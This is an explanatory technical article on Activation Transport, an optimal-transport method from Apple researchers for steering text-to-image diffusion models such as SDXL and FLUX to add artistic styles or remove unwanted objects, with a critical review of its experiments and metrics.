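# Activation Transport for text-to-image diffusion models: the Apple experiments co-authored by Marco Cuturi

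## How Activation Transport changes what an image model draws

Activation Transport (AcT) controls a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It requires no retraining and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. Seven Apple researchers introduced the technique in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, which they posted online on 30 October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Apple's web article of the same title announced the paper as a Spotlight there.

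Pau Rodríguez, Arno Blaas, Michal Klein, Luca Zappella, Nicholas Apostoloff, Marco Cuturi and Xavier Suau wrote the conference version (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025), with Rodríguez and Suau marked as equal contributors. Cuturi specializes in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics the method is named after, and co-wrote a 2019 survey of its computational side that the paper cites. The paper has no statement of who did which part, so Cuturi's share of the work, including the theory, is unknown.

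### Diffusion models, steering and transport

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over several steps. A text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. A second network, the denoiser, uses those numbers and the current noisy image to predict which part of the image is noise. A sampling rule removes some of that noise, and the denoiser runs again on the cleaner result. In the common design that *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes, the denoising happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

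The denoiser is a stack of layers, and the numbers that pass between them are its activations. Each layer has the same set of activations at every position in the picture, so a single activation can have one value in the top left corner and another in the middle. These values determine what the model draws, so activation steering changes the picture by changing some of them during generation, using a rule worked out beforehand from examples.

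AcT uses optimal transport to decide how far to change the activations, and in what way. Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total effort. The textbook example is reshaping one heap of sand into another, where the effort of moving each grain depends on how far it travels. This problem is hard in general, but it has a simple solution when the sand lies along a line and the effort is something like the squared distance. The leftmost grain goes to the leftmost place in the new heap, the next grain to the next place, and so on, so that no two grains cross. AcT relies on this one-dimensional case throughout, treating each activation separately.

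### Fitting the maps

Fitting starts with two sets of prompts. The source prompts produce the activations the user wants to change, and the target prompts produce the kind the user wants instead. To add a watercolor style, the researchers use plain captions as the source and the same captions with watercolor terms appended as the target. To remove a gorilla, they use source prompts that mention a gorilla and target prompts that leave it out. They run both sets through the model and record the activations in the layers they intend to steer.

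One image gives a value for each activation at every position, which is far too much to store across thousands of images. AcT therefore averages over positions and keeps one number per activation per prompt. (For text, it averages over tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and *Steering by Influence* (2026), which builds on AcT, does the same.) The average discards layout, so an activation that is very high in one corner can end up with the same number as one that is mildly raised everywhere. Each activation also gets only one map, which AcT applies to the sky and the foreground alike.

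Each activation now has two lists of numbers, one from the source prompts and one from the target prompts. AcT sorts both lists in increasing order and pairs the numbers by rank, smallest with smallest and largest with largest, which follows the no-crossing rule. The values from a plain caption about a cat and from its watercolor version may not be paired, because AcT matches the two distributions as wholes rather than caption by caption.

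The exact transport rule would send every value to the target value of the same rank. Storing such a rule for each of the millions of activations in a large model is impractical, so Linear-AcT, the main version of the method, replaces the rule with the straight line that best fits the sorted pairs by least squares:

T(a) = ωa + β

ω = Σãb̃ / Σã²

β = m_b − ωm_a

Here a is the activation's current value, m_a and m_b are the means of the source and target lists, and ã and b̃ are the sorted values with those means subtracted. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) misprint the denominator of ω as Σb̃² in the preprint, but the conference version is correct.

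A small example helps. Suppose that an activation takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 on four source prompts and 2, 5, 7, 10 on four target prompts. The means are 2.5 and 6. The centred source values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the centred target values are −4, −1, 1 and 4. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding gives 13, the squares of the centred source values add up to 5, and so ω = 13/5 = 2.6 and β = 6 − 2.6 × 2.5 = −0.5. (The misprinted formula would give ω = 13/34, about 0.38, which squeezes the values together when they ought to spread out.)

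| Source value | Paired target value | Linear-AcT | Mean shift | Linear-AcT at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.9 | 7.5 | 6.95 |

The mean shift in the fourth column is Mean-AcT, the simpler version, which fixes ω at 1 and adds the difference between the two means, here 3.5, to every value. This matches the target's mean but leaves the width of the distribution unchanged. The target values run from 2 to 10, but the shifted ones run only from 4.5 to 7.5. Mean-AcT moves the value 4 to 7.5, whereas Linear-AcT moves it to 9.9.

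The researchers justify Linear-AcT by that difference in width. Of the eight earlier steering methods in their comparison, six also leave ω at 1 and differ only in how they calculate the offset. One of the six, ITI-c, adds a vector found by a linear classifier, and the researchers adapted it to images as their baseline. A pure shift is adequate if the source and target distributions are equally wide. Rodríguez and colleagues plot the widths for only one model, a small language model called Gemma2-2B reading toxic and non-toxic sentences, and there the widths differ. When they differ, a shift can move activations into ranges that the later layers rarely received in training, which may make the output worse.

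When a map changes the first layer's output, it also changes the second layer's activations, so a map fitted to the second layer's original activations will be inaccurate. AcT therefore fits the maps one layer at a time, in order. After fitting the first layer's maps, it runs the prompts again with those maps applied, records the second layer's new activations, and fits the second layer's maps to them. It repeats this process through the last layer.

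As printed, the formal definition of this procedure sends the target samples through the earlier maps along with the source samples. This overshoots, because the target values are already where they should be. In the example above, 10 would go to 25.5. The team's next method, LinEAS, runs the target prompts through the unmodified network, which seems more sensible. The AcT definition may just contain a notation error.

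Fitting the maps layer by layer is only a partial solution. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of their own earlier work in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, the paper that introduced LinEAS. The fitting of each AcT map accounts for the maps before it, but not for the map's effect on later layers. They attribute unintended shifts on new prompts to this. LinEAS instead fits all the maps jointly.

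### Strength and range

A user will often want some watercolor and not the full effect. AcT provides for this with a strength setting, λ, which mixes the original value with the mapped one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Setting λ = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and λ = 1 replaces it with its fully transported value. At λ = 0.5, the value 4 from the example becomes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9.9 = 6.95, halfway between the two. The idea comes from optimal transport, where the same mixing produces a series of distributions that lead from the source to the target.

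Earlier steering methods also have a strength setting, λ, which multiplies the offset β added to an activation a, so the new value is a + λβ. Rodríguez and colleagues object that λ has no natural upper limit. A user cannot tell whether 2 is a little or a lot, and a setting that works well for one model, layer or task may work poorly for another, so each new use requires a search. In AcT, a strength of 1 always means full transport to the target distribution.

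This is a fair point, but it depends on the choice of β rather than on the mixing formula. For Mean-AcT, the formula (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) simplifies to a + λβ, exactly the form the researchers criticise. λ = 1 is meaningful because β is the measured distance between the two means, so applying all of it shifts the source mean to the target mean. An offset that comes from a classifier, as in ITI-c, points in a useful direction but has no such built-in length. The limit of 1 is a reasoned recommendation, but users can set λ higher, and the researchers' own tests go well past 1. Only experiments can show whether moving half the distance inside the network also looks like half the style in the picture.

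The other control is the range of values on which a map acts, which the researchers call the transport support. A line fitted to a limited sample is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few examples. To remove something from the output, AcT therefore applies each map only to values between the smallest and largest in the source sample. To induce something, such as a style, it applies the maps to all values.

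In the same example, where the source range is 1 to 4, if the activation takes the value 6 during generation, an induction map would send it to 15.1, far beyond anything in the target sample. A removal map would leave it at 6. Rodríguez and colleagues say that this restriction matters most when the source distribution is narrower than the target, as it often is in removal. The line is then steep, as in the example, and moves outliers a long way. The drawback of the restriction is an abrupt jump at the edge of the source range, where 4 goes to 9.9 but 4.1 stays at 4.1.

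Images add a complication that the researchers do not discuss. The range comes from averages over positions, and single positions vary more than averages do. If the check applies to each position separately, as the maps do, a removal map may well skip many positions. The image experiments reuse the range restriction, the averaging and the layer-by-layer order from the text experiments, but the researchers tested these choices only on language models, to reduce toxic text. The layer-by-layer order helped there, but mostly by less than the spread between runs.

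### Where the maps sit in SDXL and FLUX

The image experiments use two fast models. SDXL-Lightning (SDXL) is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL, trained to produce in four steps what takes the original many more. Its denoiser is a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again. FLUX.1-schnell (FLUX), from Black Forest Labs, also runs in four steps, but its denoiser is a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. In both models, Activation Transport applies its maps only in the denoiser, so the text encoder processes the prompt as it would without steering.

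In SDXL, the researchers steer all the normalization layers of the UNet, which re-centre and rescale activations to keep them within a steady range. They found that AcT worked best on these layers across their models and tasks. Their explanation, which they call naive, is that the map between source and target values is more reliable when both stay within a reasonable range.

Choosing which blocks to steer took more trial and error on FLUX. Its denoiser has multi-modal blocks, which process text and image information together, followed by uni-modal blocks. Steering the output of every block had the strongest effect, but steering the blocks nearest the model's output tended to spoil the images. The researchers settled on all the multi-modal blocks and the first 15 uni-modal ones. This modest search doesn't quite fit their comparison of methods, which lists "any layer" for AcT and a layer search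 for most of its rivals.

Rodríguez and colleagues do not specify how they fit their maps across denoising steps. Every layer of the denoiser runs once per step, so over four steps a given activation produces four sets of values for one picture, the first from nearly pure noise and the last from a nearly finished image. They could have fitted a single map to all four sets together, fitted a map at one step and reused it, or fitted a separate map for each step. Their notation has indices for the activation, layer and token, but none for the step.

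The instructions that Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) published with the *LinEAS* code also do not show how AcT treated the four generation steps of SDXL and FLUX. They describe collecting activations, learning the maps and generating images at several strengths, with the UNet's normalization layers as the target, but they do not mention generation steps. The image tests in the first LinEAS paper do not help either, because they use a model that draws the whole picture in a single step.

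Later papers on steering image models state whether they use a separate steering vector for each step, and their approaches differ. *SHIFT* (2026) defines a separate vector for each step but computes it only at the first step and reuses it for the rest. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) trains a separate vector for every combination of layer and step. The choice may matter less for a model with four steps than for one with 40, the number that *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Anyone reproducing the AcT images still has to make this choice.

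### Cost and simplifications

AcT needs little storage or computation. It stores two numbers, ω and β, for each steered activation, and two more where the range restriction applies. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate that ω and β take up 0.91 megabytes for 52 normalization layers of Gemma2-2B with 2,304 activations each, or twice that with the ranges. During generation, AcT adds one multiplication and one addition per activation, which is negligible beside the model's matrix multiplications.

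A user who settles on a fixed λ can avoid even this extra computation. If the layer before the map computes γa + δ, the map can be merged into that layer by changing γ and δ, and the steered model then runs at exactly the speed of the original. This works for maps that act on all values, but not for a removal map with a restricted range, because that map is no longer a single straight line.

Fitting Linear-AcT takes slightly longer than fitting ITI-c. It doesn't use backpropagation, which accounts for much of the computation in ordinary training, but each layer has to run twice on every prompt, once to provide the values for fitting its maps and once to pass the mapped values to the next layer. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report that fitting on language models with 32 source and 32 target sentences took 16 seconds for Linear-AcT, 4 seconds for ITI-c and 564 seconds for LinEAS, which fits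 its maps jointly.

This efficiency depends on two simplifications, which the researchers acknowledge. First, AcT treats activations as independent and gives each its own map. Apple explains that a single map for all activations, possibly a nonlinear one, would need a prohibitive amount of data and slow generation down. As a result, AcT can get every activation's distribution right and still get the combinations wrong. For example, suppose one activation is high in watercolor images only when another is low. Separate maps don't account for this relationship and can raise both at once, a combination that no watercolor prompt would produce.

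The second simplification is that the map is a straight line. The activations the researchers examined mostly have a single peak, and a line approximates those reasonably well. If the target distribution had two peaks, say because half the target prompts produced dark scenes and half produced bright ones, a line could not split one source peak in two. It would spread the values across both peaks and the gap between them. Rodríguez and colleagues name curved maps and joint distributions as future work. They also point out that a map can be no better than its prompts, since it encodes only the differences between the source set and the target set. If the watercolor captions also produce paler colours or emptier backgrounds, the map will reproduce those too.

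## Adding an artistic style by degrees

Users can prompt an image model for a sketch, but they cannot use the prompt to set how sketch-like the picture should be. On Apple's website, Rodríguez and colleagues call it impossible to make a picture "slightly more cartoonish" through wording alone. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Sliders* that changing the prompt often produces a very different composition as well.

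### Guidance and trained sliders

Many diffusion models have a guidance setting that looks like a solution. At each step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt, p, and another without it, u. The model then uses

u + s(p − u)

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 this is just the prediction with the prompt, and higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt adds. The trouble is that p − u reflects the whole prompt. If the prompt is "a cat on a sofa, art nouveau", turning s down weakens the cat along with the art nouveau. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this on SDXL by appending art nouveau tags to a prompt and raising the scale from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.5. At the low end the scene almost disappears.

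Concept Sliders offered more direct control about a year before AcT. For each attribute, such as age, weather or a style, Gandikota and colleagues train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to the model's weights. The model then runs with weights W₀ + αΔW, where W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the add-on, and α is a number the user sets when generating the picture. They leave the slider off for the early denoising steps so that the original model sets the layout before the slider alters the image. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a related method, Prompt Sliders, which trains an extra embedding (a list of numbers that acts like a new word in the prompt) and varies how much it contributes.

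Fine-tuning and LoRA both need a training run for every new concept, but AcT does not. Rodríguez and colleagues advertised this when they announced the paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and research, describing control "without requiring any fine-tuning nor LoRA".

### Six styles and 2,048 captions

The style experiment covers anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolor. As source prompts, Rodríguez and colleagues used 2,048 captions from the training set of COCO Captions, a collection of short, human-written descriptions of everyday photographs. To make the target prompts, they appended style tags generated by a Llama language model to the same captions. They then fitted one set of maps per style.

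To test the maps, the researchers applied them at a range of strengths while generating pictures from 512 COCO validation captions. The captions contain no style words, so any watercolor in a picture must come from the maps or the model's own tendencies.

On Apple's website, Rodríguez and colleagues give a much smaller number, 32 prompts per concept, and don't explain the difference. The smaller number may come from their work on LinEAS, which used 32 source and 32 target prompts. The difference matters to anyone reproducing the results, because a line fitted to 32 sorted pairs is a rougher estimate than one fitted to 2,048.

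The tags describe subjects as well as style. The watercolor list includes "wet-on-wet application" and "watercolor paper texture", which are about technique. But the impressionism list includes "water lilies, haystacks, Rouen Cathedral", the art nouveau list has "female figures", and the cyberpunk list has "androids" and "rain-soaked streets". Because AcT copies every difference between the two prompt sets, it picks up these subjects along with the style. Using more captions averages out the differences between captions, but it doesn't remove these subjects, because they are in the tags. A user who asks for an impressionist firetruck may therefore also get countryside they didn't ask for.

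The appendix also lists tags for a seventh style, photorealism, but the paper gives no results for it. Perhaps there was little to measure, because plain COCO captions already tend to produce photograph-like pictures.

### Adapting ITI-c to images

The researchers needed a method to compare with AcT, but most activation steering methods were built for text. They found that ActAdd was not applicable to images and that AurA produced noisy ones, so they used ITI-c, which they had to adapt themselves.

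ITI-c uses a classifier to separate source and target activations with a flat boundary, then pushes activations at right angles to that boundary, towards the target side. For images, the researchers trained the classifier on activations averaged over all positions, as they do for AcT, and then applied the push to each position separately. This adaptation is sensible and worked well enough to make the comparison interesting, but the results cover only two versions of AcT and a baseline that the AcT team adapted.

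### The CLIP zero-shot score

The measurements use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP turns a picture and a text each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It is trained so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the picture and the text belong together. The cosine of the angle between them is used as a similarity score.

To check for a style, Rodríguez and colleagues give CLIP a generated picture and two texts, "A picture of a {style}", with the name of the style filled in, and "A picture of something". If the picture is closer to the text with the style, it counts as having that style. The CLIP zero-shot score is the share of pictures that pass. ("Zero-shot" means that nobody trained CLIP on examples for this particular task.)

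Comparing a style only with "something" makes the test easy to pass. A picture passes as a watercolor if it is even slightly more similar to the watercolor text than to the neutral text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture with a faint wash of colour has a similarity of 0.24 to the watercolor text and 0.23 to the neutral text, while an unmistakable watercolor has 0.32 and 0.20. Both pictures pass. The test also doesn't compare styles with each other, so a picture meant to be art nouveau could pass even if it looks more like impressionism. Subject matter alone may also be enough, so a street full of neon signs could pass as cyberpunk even if it looks like an ordinary photograph.

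The larger problem for an experiment about degrees of style is that each picture gets only a yes or a no. If half the pictures pass as watercolors at λ = 0.5, every picture might be about halfway to a watercolor, with half of them just over the threshold. Or half the pictures might have become full watercolors while the rest stayed photographs. A user of a strength setting wants only the first result, but both would score 50%. The average gap between the two similarities would have been more informative, because it keeps rising after a picture has passed.

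### CLIPScore and the original scene

A style is of little use if the picture loses its subject. The researchers therefore also compare each steered picture with its original caption, without any style words, using CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the score as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is CLIP's list of numbers for the caption and v is its list for the picture. They multiply by 2.5 because the cosines they saw ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, and this stretches them to a range of about 0 to 1. Rodríguez and colleagues use the plain cosine, and their plots run from 0 to 0.3, so their numbers are not comparable with scores on the stretched scale. The plots also have a grey zone at the bottom for pictures that have lost their scene. They don't explain how they decided where it begins.

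Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to judge captions for a given picture, whereas the AcT experiment uses it to judge pictures for a given caption. Some of their tests are still reassuring. When they compared correct captions with versions that had one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time. That suggests the score would usually drop if a firetruck turned into a different vehicle. CLIPScore also did well on clip art, so it has some use outside photography. But the main tests used literal descriptions of photographs, and none of the tests show that it measures whether a picture is well drawn.

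CLIPScore also doesn't measure anything the caption leaves out. If the caption is "A sandwich is placed next to some vegetables", a steered picture can have a different sandwich, different vegetables and a new camera angle without lowering the score. The score can therefore be evidence that the picture still fits the caption, but not that the user gets the same picture in a new style, which people probably expect from a slider.

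### Results

On SDXL, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 raised the share of pictures with the desired style from about 12% without steering to about 95%. The pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. The style test is lenient, since it found the style in about 12% of the unsteered pictures even though their captions asked for no style.

The 80% is harder to interpret. If the unsteered pictures had an average cosine of 0.30, for example, the steered ones would have 0.24, but this does not mean that four fifths of the scene survived. The grey zone covers a range of low scores, so a scene can be gone well before the similarity reaches zero. Part of the drop may also be harmless, because a caption written for a photograph may fit a good watercolor of the same scene less well.

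Both versions of AcT had their highest style score at λ = 1 on both SDXL and FLUX, as the theory predicts. ITI-c did best at λ = 2 on SDXL and λ = 1 on FLUX, and its best settings in the team's language-model tests were between 2 and 8. This makes λ = 1 a reasonable first guess for full strength when using AcT on a new image model, while ITI-c users have to search for the right value.

I would not lean too heavily on the exact value.

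Two image models are a small sample, and the paper does not list every strength tested. λ = 1 was the best of the values tried, so the true peak may lie slightly to either side. A peak at 1 also doesn't show how lower values behave. Viewers still have to judge by eye whether λ = 0.5 looks like half a style, because the zero-shot score can't be used to determine this.

### What the sample pictures add

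Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that ITI-c also performs well on the numbers, and they invite readers to compare the pictures. In their view, ITI-c tends to exaggerate a style while distorting the scene. The appendix has pictures for six captions, each in all six styles, with comments on where the methods failed:

| Model and subject | Comments on AcT | Comments on ITI-c |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, plane on a lake | Linear-AcT succeeds; Mean-AcT misses art nouveau | Adds noise in art nouveau and cyberpunk |
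| SDXL, firetruck | Mean-AcT misses impressionism and art nouveau | Strongest styles, but a noisy art nouveau picture |
| SDXL, sandwich | None | Style does not build up gradually, for example in cyberpunk |
| FLUX, zebras | Linear-AcT succeeds in all styles | Misses cyberpunk and anime |
| FLUX, cat in a sink | Weak sketch and watercolor | Misses cyberpunk |
| FLUX, semi truck | Keeps the scene; mild impressionism and watercolor | Misses anime and cyberpunk |

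The comments on the sandwich are the most relevant to control by degrees. They describe a style that appears abruptly, a failure that a yes-or-no score can miss. The art nouveau cases are also informative, because Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT differ only in whether the map can stretch or squeeze the activations. Mean-AcT's failures there fit the argument for including ω, though two captions are weak evidence.

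On FLUX, AcT keeps the scene but sometimes adds too little style, even at full strength (λ = 1), which is the opposite of ITI-c's weakness on SDXL. Raising λ further lowers the average style score.

The choice of strength makes ITI-c look somewhat worse on SDXL. The "best" pictures use whichever λ gave the highest style score, regardless of how much of the scene survived. For ITI-c on SDXL this is λ = 2, where exaggeration is most likely. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the scene each method keeps at the same style score. The rows of pictures include ITI-c at lower strengths, so readers can make a rough version of this comparison, but only for the captions the researchers chose to print.

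### Missing measurements and comparisons

The text gives only three numbers for style, all approximate and all for Linear-AcT on SDXL. The FLUX results and the results for individual styles appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much individual styles differ from the average. The weak watercolors on FLUX suggest that there is some difference.

The paper has no human ratings of the pictures and no separate measure of image quality. These omissions matter because an automatic score can rise when pictures are exaggerated. *Guidance Matters*, a paper on how researchers evaluate image models, reports that simply turning up the guidance scale easily raises scores from models that predict human preferences, because the pictures match their prompts more strongly. The AcT experiments used a CLIP test instead, but a test that checks only whether a style is present has a similar weakness.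 The AcT team's later LinEAS paper, by Rodriguez and colleagues, partly addresses these omissions with a small user study and a comparison with the unsteered picture.

The CLIP test may also be less reliable for SDXL, which uses CLIP to encode prompts. If CLIP represents art nouveau inaccurately, SDXL may draw the style inaccurately and still score well on the test. FLUX is a better check because the researchers encoded its prompts with T5-XXL, a pure language model. Unfortunately, FLUX is the model without printed numbers.

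Rodríguez and colleagues cite Concept Sliders and several trained style adapters, but they don't test AcT against any of them. They could have, because Gandikota and colleagues had already published sliders for SDXL. Gandikota and colleagues had also measured how much each edit changed the picture, using LPIPS, a score for how different two images look. With their age slider, the match with the desired text rose by 3.93 points at an LPIPS distance of 0.06, compared with 1.10 points at a distance of 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier editing method. With comparable figures for AcT, readers could see what a user gives up, if anything, by skipping the training.

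The experiments also lack an even simpler comparison, with pictures generated from test captions that include the style tags. The researchers fitted AcT to imitate what the model does when the prompt contains those tags, so these pictures would be the natural benchmark for λ = 1. Scoring them with the same two CLIP measures would have taken little extra work. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether 95% is worse than, equal to or better than the result of ordinary prompting, or whether the tags alone would have reduced the picture's similarity to the caption by the same fifth.

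## Removing an unwanted object from the picture

Adding style tags to a prompt usually moves the picture toward that style, though users can't control how far. But asking a model to leave something out can make it appear. A prompt for a street "without a pink elephant" may well produce a street with one.

### Why the elephant appears

*Do not think about pink elephant!* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Rodríguez and colleagues cite, studied how CLIP's text encoder represents phrases such as "sadness not apple". If the encoder handled "not" by subtraction, the vector for the phrase would resemble the vector for "sadness" minus the vector for "apple". The average cosine similarity to that difference was only 0.27. It was 0.79 to the sum of the two vectors, and 0.86 when the sum also included the vector for "not". The encoder therefore adds "not" like any other word, and "apple" remains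 part of the phrase's representation. The table gives these figures in thousandths, presumably by mistake, since that would put every similarity near zero.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with negation to attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different words. Attention takes weighted averages, which cannot directly subtract one word from another. This makes negation harder to learn, but not impossible, because the numbers being averaged can be negative.

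They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts that paired an abstract word with an object to avoid, such as "draw despair without cat", and checked the pictures by hand. The forbidden object appeared in 75.54% of them. The rate may be lower for ordinary scenes, because a word like "despair" suggests little else to draw. When the prompt also named a replacement object, the rate fell to about half.

On Apple's website, Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that text encoders may treat a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring the grammar that connects them. Such an encoder would barely distinguish "a plate with no elephant" from "an elephant with no plate". This fits the CLIP measurements, but CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers saw the same failure in FLUX, whose prompts they encoded with T5-XXL.

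Newer image models still have the problem. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from paired prompts, one asserting something and one denying it. For two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, human raters saw the denied thing in 87.3% of the pictures that should have lacked it. (Some denials concerned properties, such as an "unlit" lamp, rather than whole objects.) GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better on the automatic score, but reached only about 0.09 out of a perfect 1. That score is harsh, since the raters found more successes than it recorded, but the failure is clearly common.

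Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested denied attributes and relations, such as "a non-red cup", on eleven model configurations. Nine scored lower on a single denial than on a single assertion. Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall accuracy was 14.5% with its original text encoder and only 14.9% with one that other researchers had trained to handle negation, though the two runs used different guidance settings. A better encoder may not help much if the denoiser has never learned to handle negation.

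### Negative prompts

Many image tools offer a separate field for things to avoid, the negative prompt. It reuses the guidance formula u + s(p − u), where p is the denoiser's prediction with the prompt and u its prediction without one. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, explain that the usual implementation replaces u with n, the prediction for the negative prompt:

n + s(p − n)

When s is above 1, the result moves past p, away from n. When s = 1, n cancels out and only p is left, so the negative prompt has no effect.

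That matters for the two models in the AcT experiments, SDXL-Lightning and FLUX.1-schnell, which Guo and Du name among the few-step models that generally run with guidance off (s = 1). Turning guidance back on doesn't solve the problem. When Guo and Du asked a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a Canadian winter landscape, with "lake" as the negative prompt and s = 2.8, the lake stayed and the trees came out badly oversaturated. In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) show that negative prompts also fail on four-step FLUX, and attribute this to the two predictions diverging when a model takes so few steps. Timing may add to the difficulty. According to *When and How Do Negative Prompts Take Effect?*, a negative prompt works by cancelling content that the main prompt has already started to produce, and four steps leave little time for that.

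Rodríguez and colleagues show examples of negative prompts failing on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. The SDXL prompt describes a banana and two pieces of cheese on a plate, then adds that a pink elephant, gorilla or white bear "cannot be seen anywhere". The negative prompt names the same animal. The Stable Diffusion 3 example follows the same pattern, with a cake instead of the banana and cheese.

The captions don't specify which SDXL the researchers used. In the main experiments, "SDXL" means the four-step SDXL-Lightning. If they used Lightning here with guidance off, the negative prompt could not have worked, and the pictures are not evidence about negative prompts in the original SDXL. But their art nouveau example varies SDXL's guidance scale, so they may have used the original model for both. The Stable Diffusion 3 pictures are better evidence, because that model normally takes many steps,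 but the researchers selected these failures and don't report how often negative prompts fail.

The wording also puts negative prompts at a disadvantage. Someone who puts "pink elephant" in the negative prompt would normally leave it out of the main prompt, but here it appears in both. Suppose, as a simplification, that "cannot be seen anywhere" has no effect and that both predictions contain the same push towards an elephant, e. The formula then gives e + s(e − e) = e, so the push remains at any guidance scale s.

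### Fitting on mentions, testing on denials

To fit the removal maps, the researchers started with 2,048 COCO captions, as they did for styles. A Llama model wrote ten phrases for each of the three animals, such as "featuring a gorilla" and "the gorilla can be clearly seen". Captions with these phrases added were the source prompts, and the same captions without them were the targets. The two sets therefore differ mainly in the animal, whereas the style tags also brought in unrelated subjects.

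To test the maps, the researchers took 512 validation captions and added denials, such as "without a gorilla" or "and a gorilla is missing". They had not fitted the maps on this wording. The maps can still work because of the weakness they are meant to correct. If "the gorilla cannot be seen" produces nearly the same activations as "the gorilla can be clearly seen", a map fitted to the second phrase will also suit the first. If a model understood some denials, its activations might already be partway to the target, and the maps could overshoot.

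The researchers could have used the denials as source prompts and plain captions as targets. That would have matched the test more closely, but the maps might then have worked less well on prompts that mention a gorilla in some other way. They don't report trying this, or how the maps affect images generated from captions that never mention a gorilla, which anyone planning to leave the maps on would need to know.

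One example shows how the strength λ affects SDXL's images. The prompt describes a plate of rice and beans with broccoli and meat, and ends "And a pink elephant is missing." At λ = 0 the elephant is prominent, and it gradually disappears as λ rises to 1. Intermediate settings are less useful here than they are for styles, since few people want an object only partly removed. They mainly help find the lowest strength that removes the elephant, so that the rest of the picture changes as little as possible.

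### Results and failures

The researchers used the same two CLIP measures as for styles, except that a low score for the animal is now good. CLIP's own trouble with negation does little harm here, because they compare the picture with the phrase "a picture of a gorilla", which contains no negation. A picture of pure noise contains no gorilla and could get an excellent animal score, so they also need the similarity to the original caption to check whether there is still a scene.

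Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that AcT removes objects more effectively than ITI-c while keeping more of the scene. They say that ITI-c needs a stronger intervention, which destroys the picture's content. They show the removal results as curves and give no numbers for them in the text. AcT worked best at a strength of λ = 1 on both SDXL and FLUX, while ITI-c worked best at λ = 4 on SDXL and λ = 5 on FLUX.

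The appendix shows pictures for each animal at these strengths, and its captions give a more mixed account:

| Model and scene | Linear-AcT | ITI-c |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, parked cars and cat at a monitor | Removes the animals | Fails on the gorilla; blurry picture for the pink elephant |
| SDXL, banana with cheese and tiered cake | Removes the animals | Tends to change the scene |
| SDXL, vase and bananas with a coin | Removes the animals but sometimes changes the scene | Changes the scene for all three animals |
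| FLUX, tiered cake | Leaves the white bear | Removes the animals |
| FLUX, bananas with a coin | Removes the animals | Removes the animals |
| FLUX, banana with cheese | Leaves the white bear | Removes the animals |
| FLUX, sandwich | Leaves the white bear and the gorilla | Removes the animals |

On SDXL, the pictures support the researchers' conclusion. On FLUX, Linear-AcT leaves an animal in four of the twelve combinations of scene and animal, while ITI-c at λ = 5 removes the animal in all twelve. The researchers chose the last two scenes to illustrate failures, so four in twelve is not a failure rate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that ITI-c "fails with concept negation".

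The narrower claim, that ITI-c damages more of the scene, may still be true on FLUX. According to the captions, both methods change other parts of the picture at high strengths, so the pictures alone aren't enough to confirm this. As with styles, a fair test would compare the scenes at strengths where both methods remove the object equally well.

The white bear is also a problem for AcT's main selling point, which is that users shouldn't need to search for a strength because λ = 1 means full transport. On FLUX, full transport leaves the bear in three of the four scenes. The range restriction on removal maps may be one reason, since it may skip the positions where the activations for the bear are strongest, but nobody has checked this.

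The pictures also give little reason to prefer Linear-AcT to the simpler Mean-AcT. The SDXL captions describe the same successes and occasional changes of scene for both methods, so shifting the activations may be enough to remove an object.

### Objects that nobody mentioned

The pink elephants, gorillas and white bears in these pictures appear only because the prompt mentions them. The easiest way to keep a gorilla out of a picture of a plate of cheese is to delete the sentence about the gorilla. As with styles, the researchers don't score the obvious benchmark, in this case pictures made from the plain captions.

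Removal is more useful when the model adds an object that the prompt doesn't mention. Guo and Du built their test around such cases, for example a bicycle without wheels. AcT's method would work poorly there because its target prompts only leave the object out, and a prompt for a bicycle that doesn't mention wheels still produces a bicycle with wheels. The source and target activations would be nearly the same, so the maps would have little effect. To fit a useful map, the researchers would need target prompts that reliably produce bicycles without wheels, and a model that could follow those prompts wouldn't need the map.

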